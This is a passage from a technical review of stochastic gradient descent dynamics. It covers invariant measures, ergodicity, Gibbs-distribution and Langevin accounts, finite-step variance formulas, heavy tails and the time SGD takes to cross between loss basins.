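The limit is very tight. With 10 layers, γ = 10⁻⁴ and c = 1, w is about 0.30, whereas a large square matrix of Gaussian entries with variance one over its width has a norm near 2. Ten layers that each shrink their input to 0.30 of its length or less produce outputs no larger than about 6.5 × 10⁻⁶. With 1,000 classes, the loss then stays within 0.00001 of ln 1000 ≈ 6.908, the loss of a network that assigns every class the same probability. For c = 1 the outputs stay below γ/√2 at any depth, so changing the number of layers doesn't help.

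The inequality in their proof in fact shows that the network ends up worse than untrained. If r is the largest layer norm before an update, the largest norm afterwards is at most

r − ηγr[1 − (r/w)^(L−2)].

Whenever r starts below w, the weights therefore shrink at every update and converge to zero. With η = 0.1 and r = 0.15, they halve roughly every 70,000 updates. All-zero weights are a stationary point when the network has at least three layers. The theorem was meant to explain how the loss can stay steady without the weights reaching a stationary point, but every run that starts strictly inside the theorem's limit converges to a stationary point.

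Theorem 4.4 requires much less of the starting weights. It assumes that the last layer has batch normalization and that this layer's trainable scale starts at no more than 2√m/γ, where m is the batch size. For m = 256 and γ = 10⁻⁴, that limit is 320,000, which any ordinary initialization satisfies. Normalized signals are at most √m in size and weight decay keeps the scale bounded, so the loss can't exceed 4m/γ + log d, where d is the number of classes.

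This bound is about 10⁷. Ninety epochs of ImageNet in batches of 256 take about 450,000 updates, and with R = 10⁷ the formula above guarantees only that the average change in loss is at most about 25,000, at 99% confidence. If we assume that the loss stays between 0 and 10, the limit drops to 0.024. The proof is sound, but it gives a useful number only if we assume a realistic range for the loss.

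Batch normalization also changes which quantities should stabilize. Under Theorem 4.3, all the weights stay bounded, so every continuous function of them should stabilize, including the size of the gradient noise. In one of the ImageNet runs the noise size did not stabilize, so Zhang and colleagues added Theorem 4.4, which bounds the loss but not all the weights. Theorem 4.4 therefore does not by itself imply that an invariant measure exists.

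### From vanishing change to an invariant measure

Getting an invariant measure requires the weights themselves to stay in a compact set, one that is closed and bounded. Zhang and colleagues prove in Theorem 5.4 that if the update maps a compact set to itself, the empirical measures have a subsequence that converges to an invariant distribution. Their proof follows a 1937 argument by Nikolay Krylov and Nikolay Bogolyubov.

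Some countable list of continuous functions φ₁, φ₂, … can approximate every continuous function on the set. The time averages of φ₁ are bounded, so they converge along some subsequence of the run lengths n. The time averages of φ₂ converge along a further subsequence, and so on. The first entry of the first subsequence, the second entry of the second, and so on form a single subsequence along which the time averages of every function in the list converge, and hence those of every continuous function.

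The limits assign a number J(φ) to each continuous function φ. J is linear, nonnegative on nonnegative functions, and equal to 1 on the constant function 1. By a standard theorem, any such J is the average under some probability distribution μ. The gap between the averages of φ and Pφ goes to zero, so φ and Pφ have the same average under μ. Since this holds for every continuous φ, μ is invariant.

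The bound on the gap allows a failure probability δ for each n. With δ = 1/n², these probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability one the bound fails only finitely often. Every limit point is therefore invariant almost surely. *Stochastic persistence and extinction for degenerate stochastic Rosenzweig-MacArthur model* (2025) uses this known property for a randomly perturbed predator-prey system. *Weak Convergence Properties of Constrained Emphatic Temporal-difference Learning* (2015) applies a version for many runs to a reinforcement learning algorithm. This version averages the laws of the iterates over time, rather than the iterates of one run. The laws already average over the noise, so the proof needs no martingale term.

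### Why the limit may not be ergodic

Theorem 5.4 first describes the limit as an ergodic distribution and then restates the result with an invariant one. The proof establishes only invariance, and the limit need not be ergodic. Some continuous maps of the plane have an orbit that alternates between neighbourhoods of two fixed points, A and B. If each stay is twice as long as the previous one, then whenever the orbit is about to leave A, it has spent about two thirds of its time near A. The empirical measure at those times therefore approaches a distribution with weight 2/3 on A and 1/3 on B. This distribution is invariant because both points are fixed, but it is not ergodic, since a run started at A stays at A.

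At the moments when the orbit is about to leave B, the time averages approach a different limit, with the weights reversed. The time averages therefore never converge. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this possibility with a counterexample by Jean-Christophe Yoccoz. A continuous update on a compact set always has at least one ergodic invariant measure, but the time averages of a given run need not converge to one.

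When only one invariant measure exists, every convergent subsequence has the same limit, so the empirical measure as a whole converges to it.

### Why the proof needs a continuous update

The last step of the proof takes the limit of the averages of Pφ, which is valid if Pφ is continuous whenever φ is. This condition, the Feller property, holds for SGD when every mini-batch gradient is continuous. The property fails for networks with ReLU activations, because the slope of ReLU(θ) = max(θ, 0) jumps from 0 to 1 at θ = 0.

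The theorem can fail because of a single kink. Take one weight, the loss

L(θ) = θ²/4 − 2θ + 2 ReLU(θ),

and η = 1. This loss is convex and has its minimum at 0. For θ > 0 its slope is θ/2, so each update halves the weight. At θ = 0 exactly, the usual software convention takes the slope of ReLU to be 0, so the computed gradient is −2 and the update moves the weight to 2. The interval [0, 2] maps into itself, as the theorem requires. A run from θ = 1 visits ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, and its empirical measure converges to a point mass at 0. But that point mass isn't invariant, because an update from 0 leads to 2. No other distribution is invariant either. Nothing in [0, 2] maps to 0, so 0 must have probability zero, and only 0 maps into the interval from 1 to 2, so that interval must have probability zero too. The same then follows for the interval from ½ to 1, and so on down to 0.

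*Weak ergodic theorem for Markov chains without invariant countably additive measures* (2018) describes a random example of the same kind on [0, 1]. This example also has no invariant probability distribution, and the Feller property fails at 0.

Bianchi, Hachem and Schechtman (2020), in *Convergence of constant step stochastic gradient descent for non-smooth non-convex functions*, give one way to repair the argument for losses with kinks. Their repair covers ReLU networks and the gradients that standard software computes. They first show that if the starting weights are drawn from a distribution with a density, then for almost every step size the run never lands exactly on a kink, so any convention for the slope there gives the same run. In the example above, this means the weights don't reach the kink in any finite number of steps, but they still converge to it.

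To obtain an invariant measure, they add two conditions. First, the distributions of the next iterate from all weights in some ball must share a common part, which gives two runs in the ball a chance to merge. Second, outside the ball, some function of the weights must decrease on average, which keeps bringing runs back. Under these conditions there is exactly one invariant measure, and the distribution of the iterate converges to it in total variation, meaning that the probabilities of all sets converge uniformly.

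Adding a little Gaussian noise to every update guarantees the overlap. The return condition is harder to establish for networks whose activations are all ReLU, so Bianchi and colleagues suggest projecting the weights back onto a ball after each update. They also prove that, as the step size goes to zero, the long-run iterates concentrate near critical points (the equivalent of stationary points for losses with kinks). Projection can create extra critical points on the surface of the ball. The concentration result is stronger than Theorem 5.4 but applies to a modified algorithm.

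*New Bounds for the Last Iterate of the Stochastic subGradient Method* (Beretta, Cesari and colleagues, 2026) keeps the Feller property in a different way for convex losses of a single weight. Let z be the distance of the weight from a region of low loss, and let m(z) be the slope there. The new distance before noise, z − ηm(z), jumps down wherever the slope jumps up. Beretta and colleagues replace it with the largest value of s − ηm(s) for s between 0 and z, or with zero if that maximum is negative. This rule is continuous and never gives a smaller distance than the original, so its chain has an invariant measure and stays at least as far from the low-loss region as the original chain.

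Under the invariant measure, the average change in any bounded function of z is zero. Applying this to z²/(2η) plus a multiple of z shows that the average excess loss is at most a constant times η. This step uses the slope, unlike the argument for Theorem 5.4. They use this bound to show that the last iterate's error after n updates is of order 1/√n when η is proportional to 1/√n and the noise always has the same distribution. If the noise distribution may depend on the weight or on time, the error can be larger by a factor of log n.

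### No mixing and no unique distribution

A rival account treats SGD as sampling from a known distribution, with a temperature T that depends on the step size. It models SGD as Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with added Gaussian noise. For small steps, the distribution of this process settles at a density proportional to exp(−L/T). This requires mixing, which means that the long-run distribution does not depend on the starting point. Zhang and colleagues do not assume mixing, and their argument allows many invariant measures, with the starting point and the noise determining which one a run approaches.

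They also object to the size of the noise in the Langevin model. Holding T fixed as η shrinks requires each update's noise to have variance proportional to η. SGD multiplies the gradient noise by η, so the variance of the gradient noise would have to grow like 1/η to match. But the noise from sampling mini-batches at given weights does not depend on the step size.

Shirokoff and Zaleski run SGD on the double-well loss (θ² − 1)²/4 with two training examples, whose losses add λθ and −λθ to it. Each update is a gradient step plus a push of ηλ to the left or right. Between either minimum and the barrier at 0, the slope is at most 2/(3√3) ≈ 0.385. If λ is below this value, the push can't overcome the slope, and for small enough η a run that has settled in one well never leaves it, so there are two invariant measures, one for each well. If λ is larger, runs cross between the wells and the invariant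 measure is unique. With λ = 0.38 and η = 0.33, the standard diffusion approximation wrongly predicts a single distribution covering both wells.

In the two-well case, each run's empirical measure converges to the measure of the well where it ends up. Theorem 5.4 describes only the limits for a single run, so it doesn't give the probability that a run ends up in each well.

SGD can also have no invariant measure around the best solution. Shirokoff and Zaleski construct a loss whose global minimum, at θ = 0, is also its flattest, with two worse minima at ±1.35. For λ between about 1.47 and 1.85, SGD has exactly two invariant measures, one around each of the worse minima, and a run that starts at the global minimum leaves it and never returns.

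Proofs that the invariant measure is unique rely on noise that can move the weights anywhere. *An Analysis of Constant Step Size SGD in the Non-convex Regime* (2020) shows that the chain can reach every region of positive size from any start and, with probability one, keeps returning to it. *Is Stochastic Gradient Descent Effective?* (2025), which models SGD as a diffusion, proves that a stationary distribution exists, but proves uniqueness only when the noise acts in every direction. Mini-batch noise from a finite dataset, however, takes only finitely many values, and it cannot act in every direction when there are more weights than examples.

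Park and Yun (2025), in *Description of the Training Process of Neural Networks via Ergodic Theorem*, extend the framework of Zhang and colleagues by assuming a compact weight space, a continuous update and noise with a density. The chain's long-run behavior then doesn't depend on where it started, and all time averages converge. To keep the weights in the compact set, they alter the loss so that it rises steeply near the boundary.

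They also propose using the running average of log ‖I − η∇²L‖, where ∇²L is the Hessian, to test whether training has converged. They read persistently negative values as a sign of convergence to a minimum. The two-point example contradicts this reading. With η = ½ the quantity is always log ½, which is negative, yet the weight keeps moving throughout [0, 1]. In the sine example at η = 0.025, the average is about −2.7 while the gradient norm stays near 90. A negative value shows that nearby runs with the same noise approach one another, which can happen without any of them coming to rest.

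### What the framework leaves unanswered

Zhang and colleagues state that their theorems concern the change in the loss and do not show how low it is, whether the weights are near an optimum, or how well the network will do on new data. They do not know whether time averages always converge when the update comes from gradient descent on a neural network, since Yoccoz's counterexample uses a general continuous map.

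They also ask how the invariant measures of different architectures and optimizers differ, and which kinds of dynamics approach their invariant measures fastest. They would like to describe how training moves from one invariant measure to another when the step size drops, because their result on step sizes covers only the first update after the drop. They relate invariance to how sharpness adapts to the step size, but call that argument heuristic and somewhat speculative.

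Their theorems also give no information about the last iterate. The results of Shirokoff and Zaleski and of Bianchi and colleagues do, because they describe the distribution of the weights after a given update. However, Shirokoff and Zaleski assume that the loss is a sum of functions of one weight each, and Bianchi and colleagues add noise and projection to the algorithm.

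## The view that training samples from a known distribution set by the step size

The theorems of Zhang and colleagues allow an invariant measure of almost any shape. The rival account models SGD as Langevin dynamics, which gives the invariant measure a density proportional to exp(−L/T), where L is the loss and the temperature T is proportional to the step size η. This is the Gibbs distribution, which physicists use to describe a body that exchanges heat with surroundings at temperature T. If it also described SGD, the loss function and T would be enough to determine where the loss levels off and how a run divides its time among the minima.

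### The variance near a minimum

Near a minimum with curvature h, the loss is about ½hθ², if we measure θ from the minimum. Let the gradient noise ξ have variance σ². The update is then θ ← (1 − ηh)θ − ηξ. As in the two-point example, the noise is independent of the current weight, so the variance V under the invariant measure satisfies

V = (1 − ηh)²V + η²σ².

Expanding the square gives 2ηhV − η²h²V = η²σ², and therefore

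V = ησ² / (h(2 − ηh)).

The diffusion approximation drops the term η²h²V. Its variance is ησ²/(2h), which is too small by a factor of 2/(2 − ηh).

| ηh | Exact variance (in units of σ²/h²) | Diffusion approximation | Exact ÷ approximate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.053 | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 1.9 | 19 | 0.95 | 20 |

At ηh = 1, each update cancels the current displacement and leaves only −ηξ, so V = η²σ². The diffusion approximation gives half that value. As ηh approaches 2, the exact variance grows without limit while the approximate one stays finite. This range matters in practice because, as Schmid and Murray (2026) point out in *Stochastic learning flow*, gradient descent typically drives networks to curvatures where ηh is close to 2.

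With many weights, the curvature becomes the Hessian matrix K and the noise variance becomes a covariance matrix C. Liu, Ziyin and Ueda (2020), in *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent*, showed that the covariance matrix Σ of the weights satisfies

ΣK + KΣ − ηKΣK = ηC.

The noise needs a finite covariance but doesn't have to be Gaussian. They also solved the case with momentum μ, where the error factor becomes 2/(2 − ηh/(1 + μ)). At ηh = 1 and μ = 0.9, the diffusion approximation is about 26% too small.

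### From a variance to a temperature

On the loss ½hθ², the Gibbs density is a Gaussian with variance T/h. Setting this equal to the diffusion variance ησ²/(2h) gives

T = ησ²/2.

The temperature T no longer depends on the curvature, so it is the same at every minimum and in every direction. Larger batches have less gradient noise, so T is proportional to the step size divided by the batch size.

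The same temperature T applies to losses that are not quadratic. Suppose p is the density of the weights across a huge number of independent runs, and one unit of time is 1/η updates. The gradient moves probability downhill, with flow −p∇L, and the noise spreads it from dense regions to sparse ones, with flow −T∇p. The two flows cancel everywhere if ∇p/p = −∇L/T, which makes p proportional to exp(−L/T). Using a single number T in the second flow assumes that the noise is isotropic, meaning it has the same variance in every direction, and that this variance is the same at all weights.

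Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, brought this kind of calculation into wide use. To sample from a Bayesian posterior, the distribution of a model's parameters given the data, they proposed tuning the step size until SGD's own distribution came as close to the posterior as possible. They assumed that the noise is Gaussian with constant covariance, that the steps are small enough to approximate SGD by a diffusion, and that the run stays where the loss is nearly quadratic. They allowed the noise to be anisotropic. Their covariance equation is the one above without the term ηKΣK, and its solution matches the Gibbs distribution for L only if C is a multiple of the identity matrix.

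At finite step sizes, the temperature differs between directions even when the noise is isotropic. In a direction with curvature h, the exact variance V corresponds to a temperature of hV = ησ²/(2 − ηh), which is higher in sharper directions. The temperature in a direction with ηh = 1 is nearly twice that in a direction with ηh = 0.1.

Mini-batch noise is also far from isotropic. Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, computed its covariance for small networks on image data and found that its rank was between 0.3% and 2% of the number of weights. Theorists often approximate the noise covariance C near a minimum as proportional to the curvature K, so that C = aK, though Liu and colleagues call this somewhat crude. Under that approximation, with a small step size η, the weights have variance ηa/2 in every direction.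 In a valley with curvatures 1 and 100, the weights under SGD would form a round cloud, whereas a Gibbs distribution would have 100 times as much variance along the flat direction as along the steep one.

The Gibbs distribution may not even exist. Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2023), in *Law of Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, consider a model with two weights that predicts uwx, so that doubling u and halving w changes nothing. Every point on the curve uw = c has the same loss, and the curve runs off to infinity. The total of exp(−L/T) over all weights is infinite, so no probability distribution has that form. Gradient descent with added isotropic noise does wander off along the curve, but SGD doesn't. If s is the slope of the mini-batch loss with respect to the product uw, the update is

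u ← u − ηws,  w ← w − ηus,

and it multiplies u² − w² by 1 − η²s². Each batch with a nonzero slope therefore brings the two weights closer to equal size, if the steps are small. A little weight decay would make the Gibbs distribution exist, but its shape along the curve would still ignore this effect.

### How a run divides its time among minima

Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2024), in *What Is the Long-Run Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent?*, worked with the discrete update throughout and allowed noise that is not isotropic. They assume that the loss grows without limit far away, that its curvature is bounded, that its stationary points form finitely many connected pieces, and that the noise acts in every direction at all weights. They prove four results for small enough step sizes:

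1. The probability of being away from all the stationary points is at most exp(−c/η) for some positive c.
2. The weights are concentrated near the pieces with the lowest "energy", a number that depends on both the loss and the noise.
3. The probability of being near any other piece is roughly exp(−ΔE/η), where ΔE is its energy above the lowest. The step size plays the part of a temperature.
4. For each saddle or maximum there is some minimum that the run visits exponentially more often.

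The first result applies only once η is small enough for the chosen distance, so it doesn't conflict with the Cantor example, where η = 2/3 and the weight never comes within 1/6 of the minimum.

The energies depend on how unlikely it is for noise to move the weights against the gradient. The gradient alone moves the weights downhill, but to go uphill, a run of noise must cancel the gradient and push the weights the other way. When the noise is Gaussian with constant variance σ², the most likely climb retraces the downhill path in reverse, and the probability of climbing a height Δ is about exp(−2Δ/(ησ²)). A minimum has low energy if it is easy to reach and hard to leave. With this noise, the energies are 2L/σ² plus a constant, which recovers the Gibbs distribution with T = ησ²/2.

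If the noise varies from place to place, the deepest minimum need not be the most visited. Suppose a shallow well lies 1 below the barrier and has noise variance 1, while a deep well lies 2 below the barrier and has noise variance 4. The time to leave a well grows roughly as e^(V/η), where η is the step size and V is twice the well's depth divided by its noise variance. V is therefore 2 × 1/1 = 2 for the shallow well and 2 × 2/4 = 1 for the deep one. At η = 0.1, the run spends about e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000 times as long in the shallow well, ignoring factors outside the exponentials.

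Azizian and colleagues apply this to a noise model based on earlier network experiments, in which the noise variance is proportional to the loss and larger in sharper directions. For one weight with loss L and curvature h, let the noise variance be σ²hL. The barrier to climbing from loss a to loss b is then (2/(σ²h)) ln(b/a). The barrier to reaching a loss of 1 is only 1.5 times as high from 0.001 as from 0.01, but halving the curvature doubles it. So in this model flatness matters more than depth.

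The cost of leaving a minimum where the loss is exactly zero is infinite, so a run that reaches one never leaves. The theorems exclude this case because they require noise everywhere. They also assume that every transition has a finite cost, which fails in the double-well example of Shirokoff and Zaleski when the pushes are too weak to cross the barrier. Even where the theorems apply, a run may need exponentially many updates to visit the minima in these proportions.

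### Free energy in trained networks

No histogram can cover a space with thousands of dimensions, so researchers cannot check the Gibbs form in a network directly. They can test one of its consequences. The Gibbs distribution minimizes the free energy

F = U − TS,

where U is the average loss and S is the entropy, which measures how widely the distribution is spread. For example, a Gaussian with variance V on the loss ½hθ² has U = hV/2 and S = ½ ln V plus a constant. F is then smallest at V = T/h, which is the Gibbs variance.

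Sadrtdinov and colleagues proposed that SGD minimizes F at a temperature that rises with the step size. They tested this in the runs described earlier, which kept the weights of an 8-channel and a 64-channel network on a sphere of fixed radius. Each batch held 128 images drawn independently. To estimate the entropy, they took 1,000 weight vectors from each run, linked each vector to its 50 nearest neighbours and measured the total length of the links, which grows as the weights spread out. A reliable estimate in so many dimensions would need impractically many samples, so they assumed only that their estimate rises and falls with the true entropy.

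For the small network, the loss and entropy at the end of training both rose with the step size. At very large step sizes, they approached the values for weights spread evenly over the sphere. At intermediate step sizes, the temperature was well defined and rose smoothly with the step size. The large network behaved the same way for step sizes from 0.001 to 0.01. At smaller step sizes, its loss and entropy kept falling together during training, and the temperature computed along the run decayed towards zero, as it would for a run converging to a single point.

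The experiments could not confirm that the large network would reach a minimum that fits every image. Near such a minimum, the mini-batch gradients should shrink in proportion to the full gradient, but they shrank only as about its 0.78 power. This exponent rose towards 1 with fewer training images.

This is a fairly weak test of the Gibbs form because the experiment doesn't measure temperature independently. The researchers define T as the slope dU/dS, so the hypothesis passes whenever the loss curves upward as a function of entropy. Many other distributions pass too. Suppose the loss is quadratic and the distribution keeps any fixed shape, even that of a Cantor set smeared with a little noise, and only grows wider as η rises. The entropy is still ½ ln V plus a constant, so the slope is hV, which rises with η.

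Chaudhari and Soatto's free-energy theorem is more general, but part of it is true by definition. They replace the loss with a potential Φ, defined as −T times the logarithm of the stationary density, and every positive density minimizes the free energy built from its own Φ. Their substantive claims are that Φ depends on the data and the architecture but not on the step size, and that it equals the loss only if the noise is isotropic.

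### The ideal gas and the rescaling symmetry

Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025), in *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics*, extended the analogy from temperature to pressure and volume. They consider networks in which all the weights are scale-invariant, so the gradient is perpendicular to the weight vector and shrinks like 1/r, where r is the vector's length. Let the noise at r = 1 have variance σ² in each of the d − 1 perpendicular directions, where d is the number of weights. If we neglect the full gradient, each update adds about η²σ²(d − 1)/r² to r², while weight decay with constant γ removes about 2ηγr². At the length where these balance,

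γ · r²/2 = ((d − 1)/2) · ησ²/(2r²).

The last factor is the temperature of the distribution over directions. If we call γ the pressure and r²/2 the volume, the relation is the ideal gas law, pV = RT, with R = (d − 1)/2.

The analogy also predicts how the entropy responds to the training settings:

∂S/∂ log η − ∂S/∂ log γ = (d − 1)/2.

In thermodynamics, such an equation between derivatives is called a Maxwell relation. They tested it on a narrow version of the image classifier ResNet-18 with 43,692 weights, trained on CIFAR-10 for a million updates at many combinations of η and γ. Once they smoothed the noisy entropy estimates, the two sides agreed to within about 3%. The noise strength σ², which is fixed in the theory, varied mainly with the product ηγ. They couldn't test whether the free energy was at its minimum, because the potential Φ has no known formula when the noise is anisotropic.

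Itin (2026), in *Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning*, explained why the entropy relation still holds when the assumption of fixed noise fails. Suppose a run with step size η and weight decay γ is repeated on the same batches, with its starting weights multiplied by √α, its step size by α and its weight decay by 1/α. The shrinkage factor 1 − ηγ doesn't change. The gradient at the scaled weights is 1/√α times as large, and the step size is α times as large, so each gradient step is √α times as long. The new run's weights are therefore exactly √α times the old run's throughout training.

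The invariant measure at the new settings is then an enlarged copy of the old one. Its entropy is larger by (d − 1) ln √α, because the weights spread over a sphere with d − 1 dimensions. Letting α approach 1 gives the entropy relation. The argument requires only that the noise is scale invariant and that the separate runs settle into corresponding distributions. It doesn't need the Gibbs form or small steps. The 3% agreement is therefore a useful check on the entropy estimates, but it isn't evidence that the network behaves like a gas in equilibrium. The symmetry also explains why σ² depended on ηγ, since the rescaling leaves that product unchanged.

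### Stationary does not mean equilibrium

In physics, equilibrium requires both an unchanging distribution and detailed balance, meaning that moves from any region A to any region B are as frequent as moves from B to A. A film of the process would then look the same when played backwards.

The two-point example fails this requirement. At η = ½ the weight can jump from 0.3 to 0.15, but from 0.15 it can go only to 0.075 or 0.575, so it can't return to 0.3 in one step. The uniform distribution is invariant, but the sequence of weights looks different in reverse.

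With two or more weights, a stationary distribution can also contain a steady circulation, which physicists call a probability current. Suppose two weights have ηh = 0.5 and ηh = 0.1, and one random kick ξ with variance 1 hits both at each update:

θ₁ ← 0.5θ₁ + ξ,  θ₂ ← 0.9θ₂ + ξ.

A kick moves the weights along the diagonal. The first weight then returns quickly and the second slowly, so the path back bends towards the θ₂ axis. A kick in the opposite direction produces the same path reflected through the origin, which turns the same way. We can measure the rotation by the average of θ₁θ₂′ − θ₂θ₁′, where primes mark the values after the update. The covariance of the two weights is 1/(1 − 0.45) ≈ 1.82, and the average is (0.9 − 0.5) times this, or about 0.73. The distribution of the weights never changes, but the average would be −0.73 if the sequence of weights were reversed.

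If the two kicks were independent, the covariance would be zero and the circulation would stop, even if the kicks differed in size. Itin proves the general version for SGD on a quadratic loss with Gaussian noise and fixed weight lengths. The process is reversible exactly when the curvature and noise matrices commute, that is, share their principal axes. Under the approximation C = aK, nothing circulates, even though the noise is anisotropic and the distribution is not the Gibbs distribution for the loss. Chaudhari and Soatto's claim that anisotropic noise always adds a circulating force is therefore too strong.

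Chaudhari and Soatto looked for circulation in a small fully connected network trained for 100,000 epochs on images of handwritten digits reduced to 7 × 7 pixels. They recorded the weights after each epoch and found slow oscillating components, though no sharp peaks in the frequency spectrum, and correlations that persisted over long intervals. The correlations don't establish circulation, because even without it a weight stays correlated with its earlier values for about 1/(ηh) updates, where η is the step size and h is the curvature. At their step size of 0.001, a direction with curvature 0.01 would stay correlated for about 100,000 updates.

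They also give a two-weight example in which the process circles a saddle point, built by adding a rotating force to the force from a double-well potential while keeping the noise isotropic. The combined force is not the gradient of any loss function, so the example does not show what SGD would do. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) lists flat directions of the loss, along with anisotropic noise, as a possible source of circular currents. The best evidence for irreversibility in realistic networks is Itin's measurement of time asymmetry over finite stretches of training.

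### When the variance does not exist

The variance formula at the start of this section assumes that every batch has the same curvature. In a regression, the curvature varies with the input. Suppose y = θ*x + z, where x is a standard normal input and z is an error with variance σ². With the loss ½(θx − y)², the distance e = θ − θ* follows

e ← (1 − ηx²)e + ηxz.

The average of x² is 1 and the average of x⁴ is 3, so the variance satisfies V = (1 − 2η + 3η²)V + η²σ². This gives

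V = ησ²/(2 − 3η),

a formula that Li and Wu (2026), in *Gaussian Limits for SGD Without Stationary Moments*, state for η below 2/3. The average curvature is 1, so the constant-curvature formula would give ησ²/(2 − η), which is finite up to η = 2. At η = 0.1 the two differ by about 12%, and at η = 0.6 the true variance is seven times as large.

At η = 1 the invariant measure still exists, but its variance is infinite. The average logarithm of |1 − x²| is about −0.42, so the updates contract on average, which is the condition Camuto and colleagues use. Occasional large inputs increase the error often enough to give the distribution a heavy tail, in which the probability of being farther than r from θ* falls only as a power of r. The average distance from θ* is finite because |1 − x²| averages 0.97, which is less than 1. The average loss is infinite, so the running average of the loss along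 a single run grows without limit.

Schmid and Murray's equation for the covariance of the weights includes this effect. With one weight and a quadratic loss, it gives

V = ησ²/(2h − η⟨H²⟩),

where ⟨H²⟩ is the average over batches of the squared curvature. In the regression, ⟨H²⟩ = 3 and the formula agrees with the exact one. If all batches have curvature h, it reduces to the formula at the start of this section. Variation in curvature between batches always makes ⟨H²⟩ larger than h², so it lowers the step size at which the variance becomes infinite.

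The diffusion approximation also produces heavy tails. Ziyin and colleagues solved it for regression and found a power-law distribution whose exponent depends on the step size. For normal inputs and batches of one example, their formula puts the threshold at η = 1 in the notation used here, but the correct value is 2/3.

Correlated inputs can make every moment of the error infinite, including its average size. Li and Wu let each input repeat the previous one with probability ρ, and otherwise drew a new standard normal value. Every moment is then infinite for every η below 2/3. With ρ = ½ and η = 0.1, an input larger than about 5.5 in absolute value more than doubles the size of the error each time it repeats. Each further repetition is only half as likely, so the growth outweighs the falling probability. Only about four in a hundred million fresh draws are that large. As η goes to zero, the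 distribution still approaches a Gaussian with variance ησ²/2, as it does for independent inputs. If the regression errors are also Gaussian, then at η = 0.01 the two distributions' probabilities for any event differ by at most about 0.004. A histogram of the weights would look Gaussian, and the sample variance would look stable until one of the rare large inputs arrived.

Azizian and colleagues point out that results on heavy tails concern weights very far from the origin, while their own theorems concern the neighbourhoods of stationary points, so both can be true.

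Heavy tails in the weights are distinct from heavy tails in the gradient noise. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) reviews measurements suggesting that the noise in deep networks often follows a heavy-tailed law, and proposals to model it with infinite-variance distributions. With a finite training set, such a model can only be an approximation over a limited range, because mini-batch noise takes finitely many values at any given weights and so has finite variance. In the regression, the weights can have infinite variance even when the noise has finite variance at each setting of the weights.

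## The view that training stops before any distribution is reached

An invariant measure describes training that has run long enough for the starting point to stop affecting the distribution of the weights. Real runs stop after a fixed number of updates, about 450,000 for the 90-epoch ImageNet recipe. If the starting point still matters by then, an invariant measure may exist, and even have a known formula, without describing any network that anyone has trained.

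### The time to cross between basins

Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Convergence Time of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Landscapes*, estimated how many updates SGD needs on average to reach the global minimum. For small step sizes η, this number is roughly e^(E/η), where E depends on the starting point, the loss and the noise. With Gaussian noise of variance σ², climbing a height Δ in the loss adds 2Δ/σ² to E, as in the earlier account.

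If E = 1 and η = 0.1, the time is about e¹⁰, or 22,000 updates, a small part of a training run. Halving the step size raises the time to e²⁰, or about 5 × 10⁸ updates, more than a thousand ImageNet runs.

By the same formula, SGD typically crosses only barriers below about η ln n in n updates. For 450,000 updates, ln n is 13, so the limit is 1.3 at η = 0.1 and 0.13 at η = 0.01. Training ten times longer raises ln n only to 15.3, so the step size affects the limit far more than the length of the run does.

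Azizian and colleagues illustrate the formula on a loss with two weights and three basins in a row. The global minimum is in the first basin, and the runs start in the middle one. Some runs cross directly into the first basin, while others fall into the third, which is deeper than the middle one, and have to climb out. The average time to reach the global minimum depends on the climb from the bottom of the third basin to the pass that leads to the global minimum, even though some runs never visit the third basin. They ran SGD 500 times at each of several step sizes η. The logarithm of the time rose linearly with 1/η, and a line with the predicted slope fitted the data almost as well as a free fit (R² of 0.97 against 0.99). The times formed two clusters, one for each route.

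The problem gets worse with more weights if the final loss must be close to its minimum. Near a minimum, noise adds about ησ²/4 to the loss in each of the d directions. Ending within ε of the minimum loss therefore requires η of about 4ε/(dσ²), and the exponent 2Δ/(ησ²) becomes Δd/(2ε). With d = 100, Δ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the time is e⁵⁰⁰ updates. The exponential lower bound of Ozgul and colleagues, described earlier, is of this kind and applies to fixed step sizes of order ε/d.

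None of this gives the height of the barriers in a neural network. If all the bad minima are shallow enough, the exponent is small and crossing is quick. The theorem also requires noise in every direction, which mini-batches from a finite dataset don't always supply.

### Weights that drift after the loss is flat

Even inside one basin, the weights can take a long time to settle into a distribution. *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD* (2021) measured how far the weights of pre-trained networks moved as training continued after performance had converged. In a variety of architectures, the squared distance from the starting point grew as a power kᶜ of the number of updates k. Ordinary diffusion has c = 1, and physicists call growth with any other exponent anomalous diffusion.

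Such growth can't continue forever under an invariant measure with finite variance. If the total variance of the weights is V, the expected squared distance between two iterates is at most 4V. But the growth can last for a whole run. In a direction with curvature h and variance V, the expected squared displacement over k updates is

2V(1 − (1 − ηh)ᵏ),

which levels off only after several times 1/(ηh) updates. Take one direction with ηh = 0.1 and another with ηh = 0.0001. After 100 updates the first has reached its ceiling and the second is at 1% of it. After 10,000 updates the second is still only at 63%. A network has curvatures on many scales, so some directions are levelling off at any given time, and their sum can look like a power law throughout. The formula assumes that the distribution is already invariant, so growing displacement alone is no evidence of a transient.

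A better test is to start the measurement at different updates. If the distribution of the weights has stopped changing, the displacement over the next 1,000 updates can't depend on when the measurement starts. *Anomalous diffusion dynamics of learning in deep neural networks* (2020) reports that it did depend on this. Early in training the squared displacement grew faster than in ordinary diffusion, and later it grew more slowly. After 500 epochs (24,000 updates) the pattern stopped changing. Those networks were clearly in a transient at first, and afterwards their motion over such intervals was at least consistent with an invariant measure.

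The flattest directions are the hardest to assess. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* cites work in which SGD slows down along such directions and can get stuck there, while Langevin dynamics does not. If the noise variance is proportional to the curvature, as theorists often assume, both the pull towards the minimum and the noise are weak in a flat direction.

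### Curvature that rises to meet the step size

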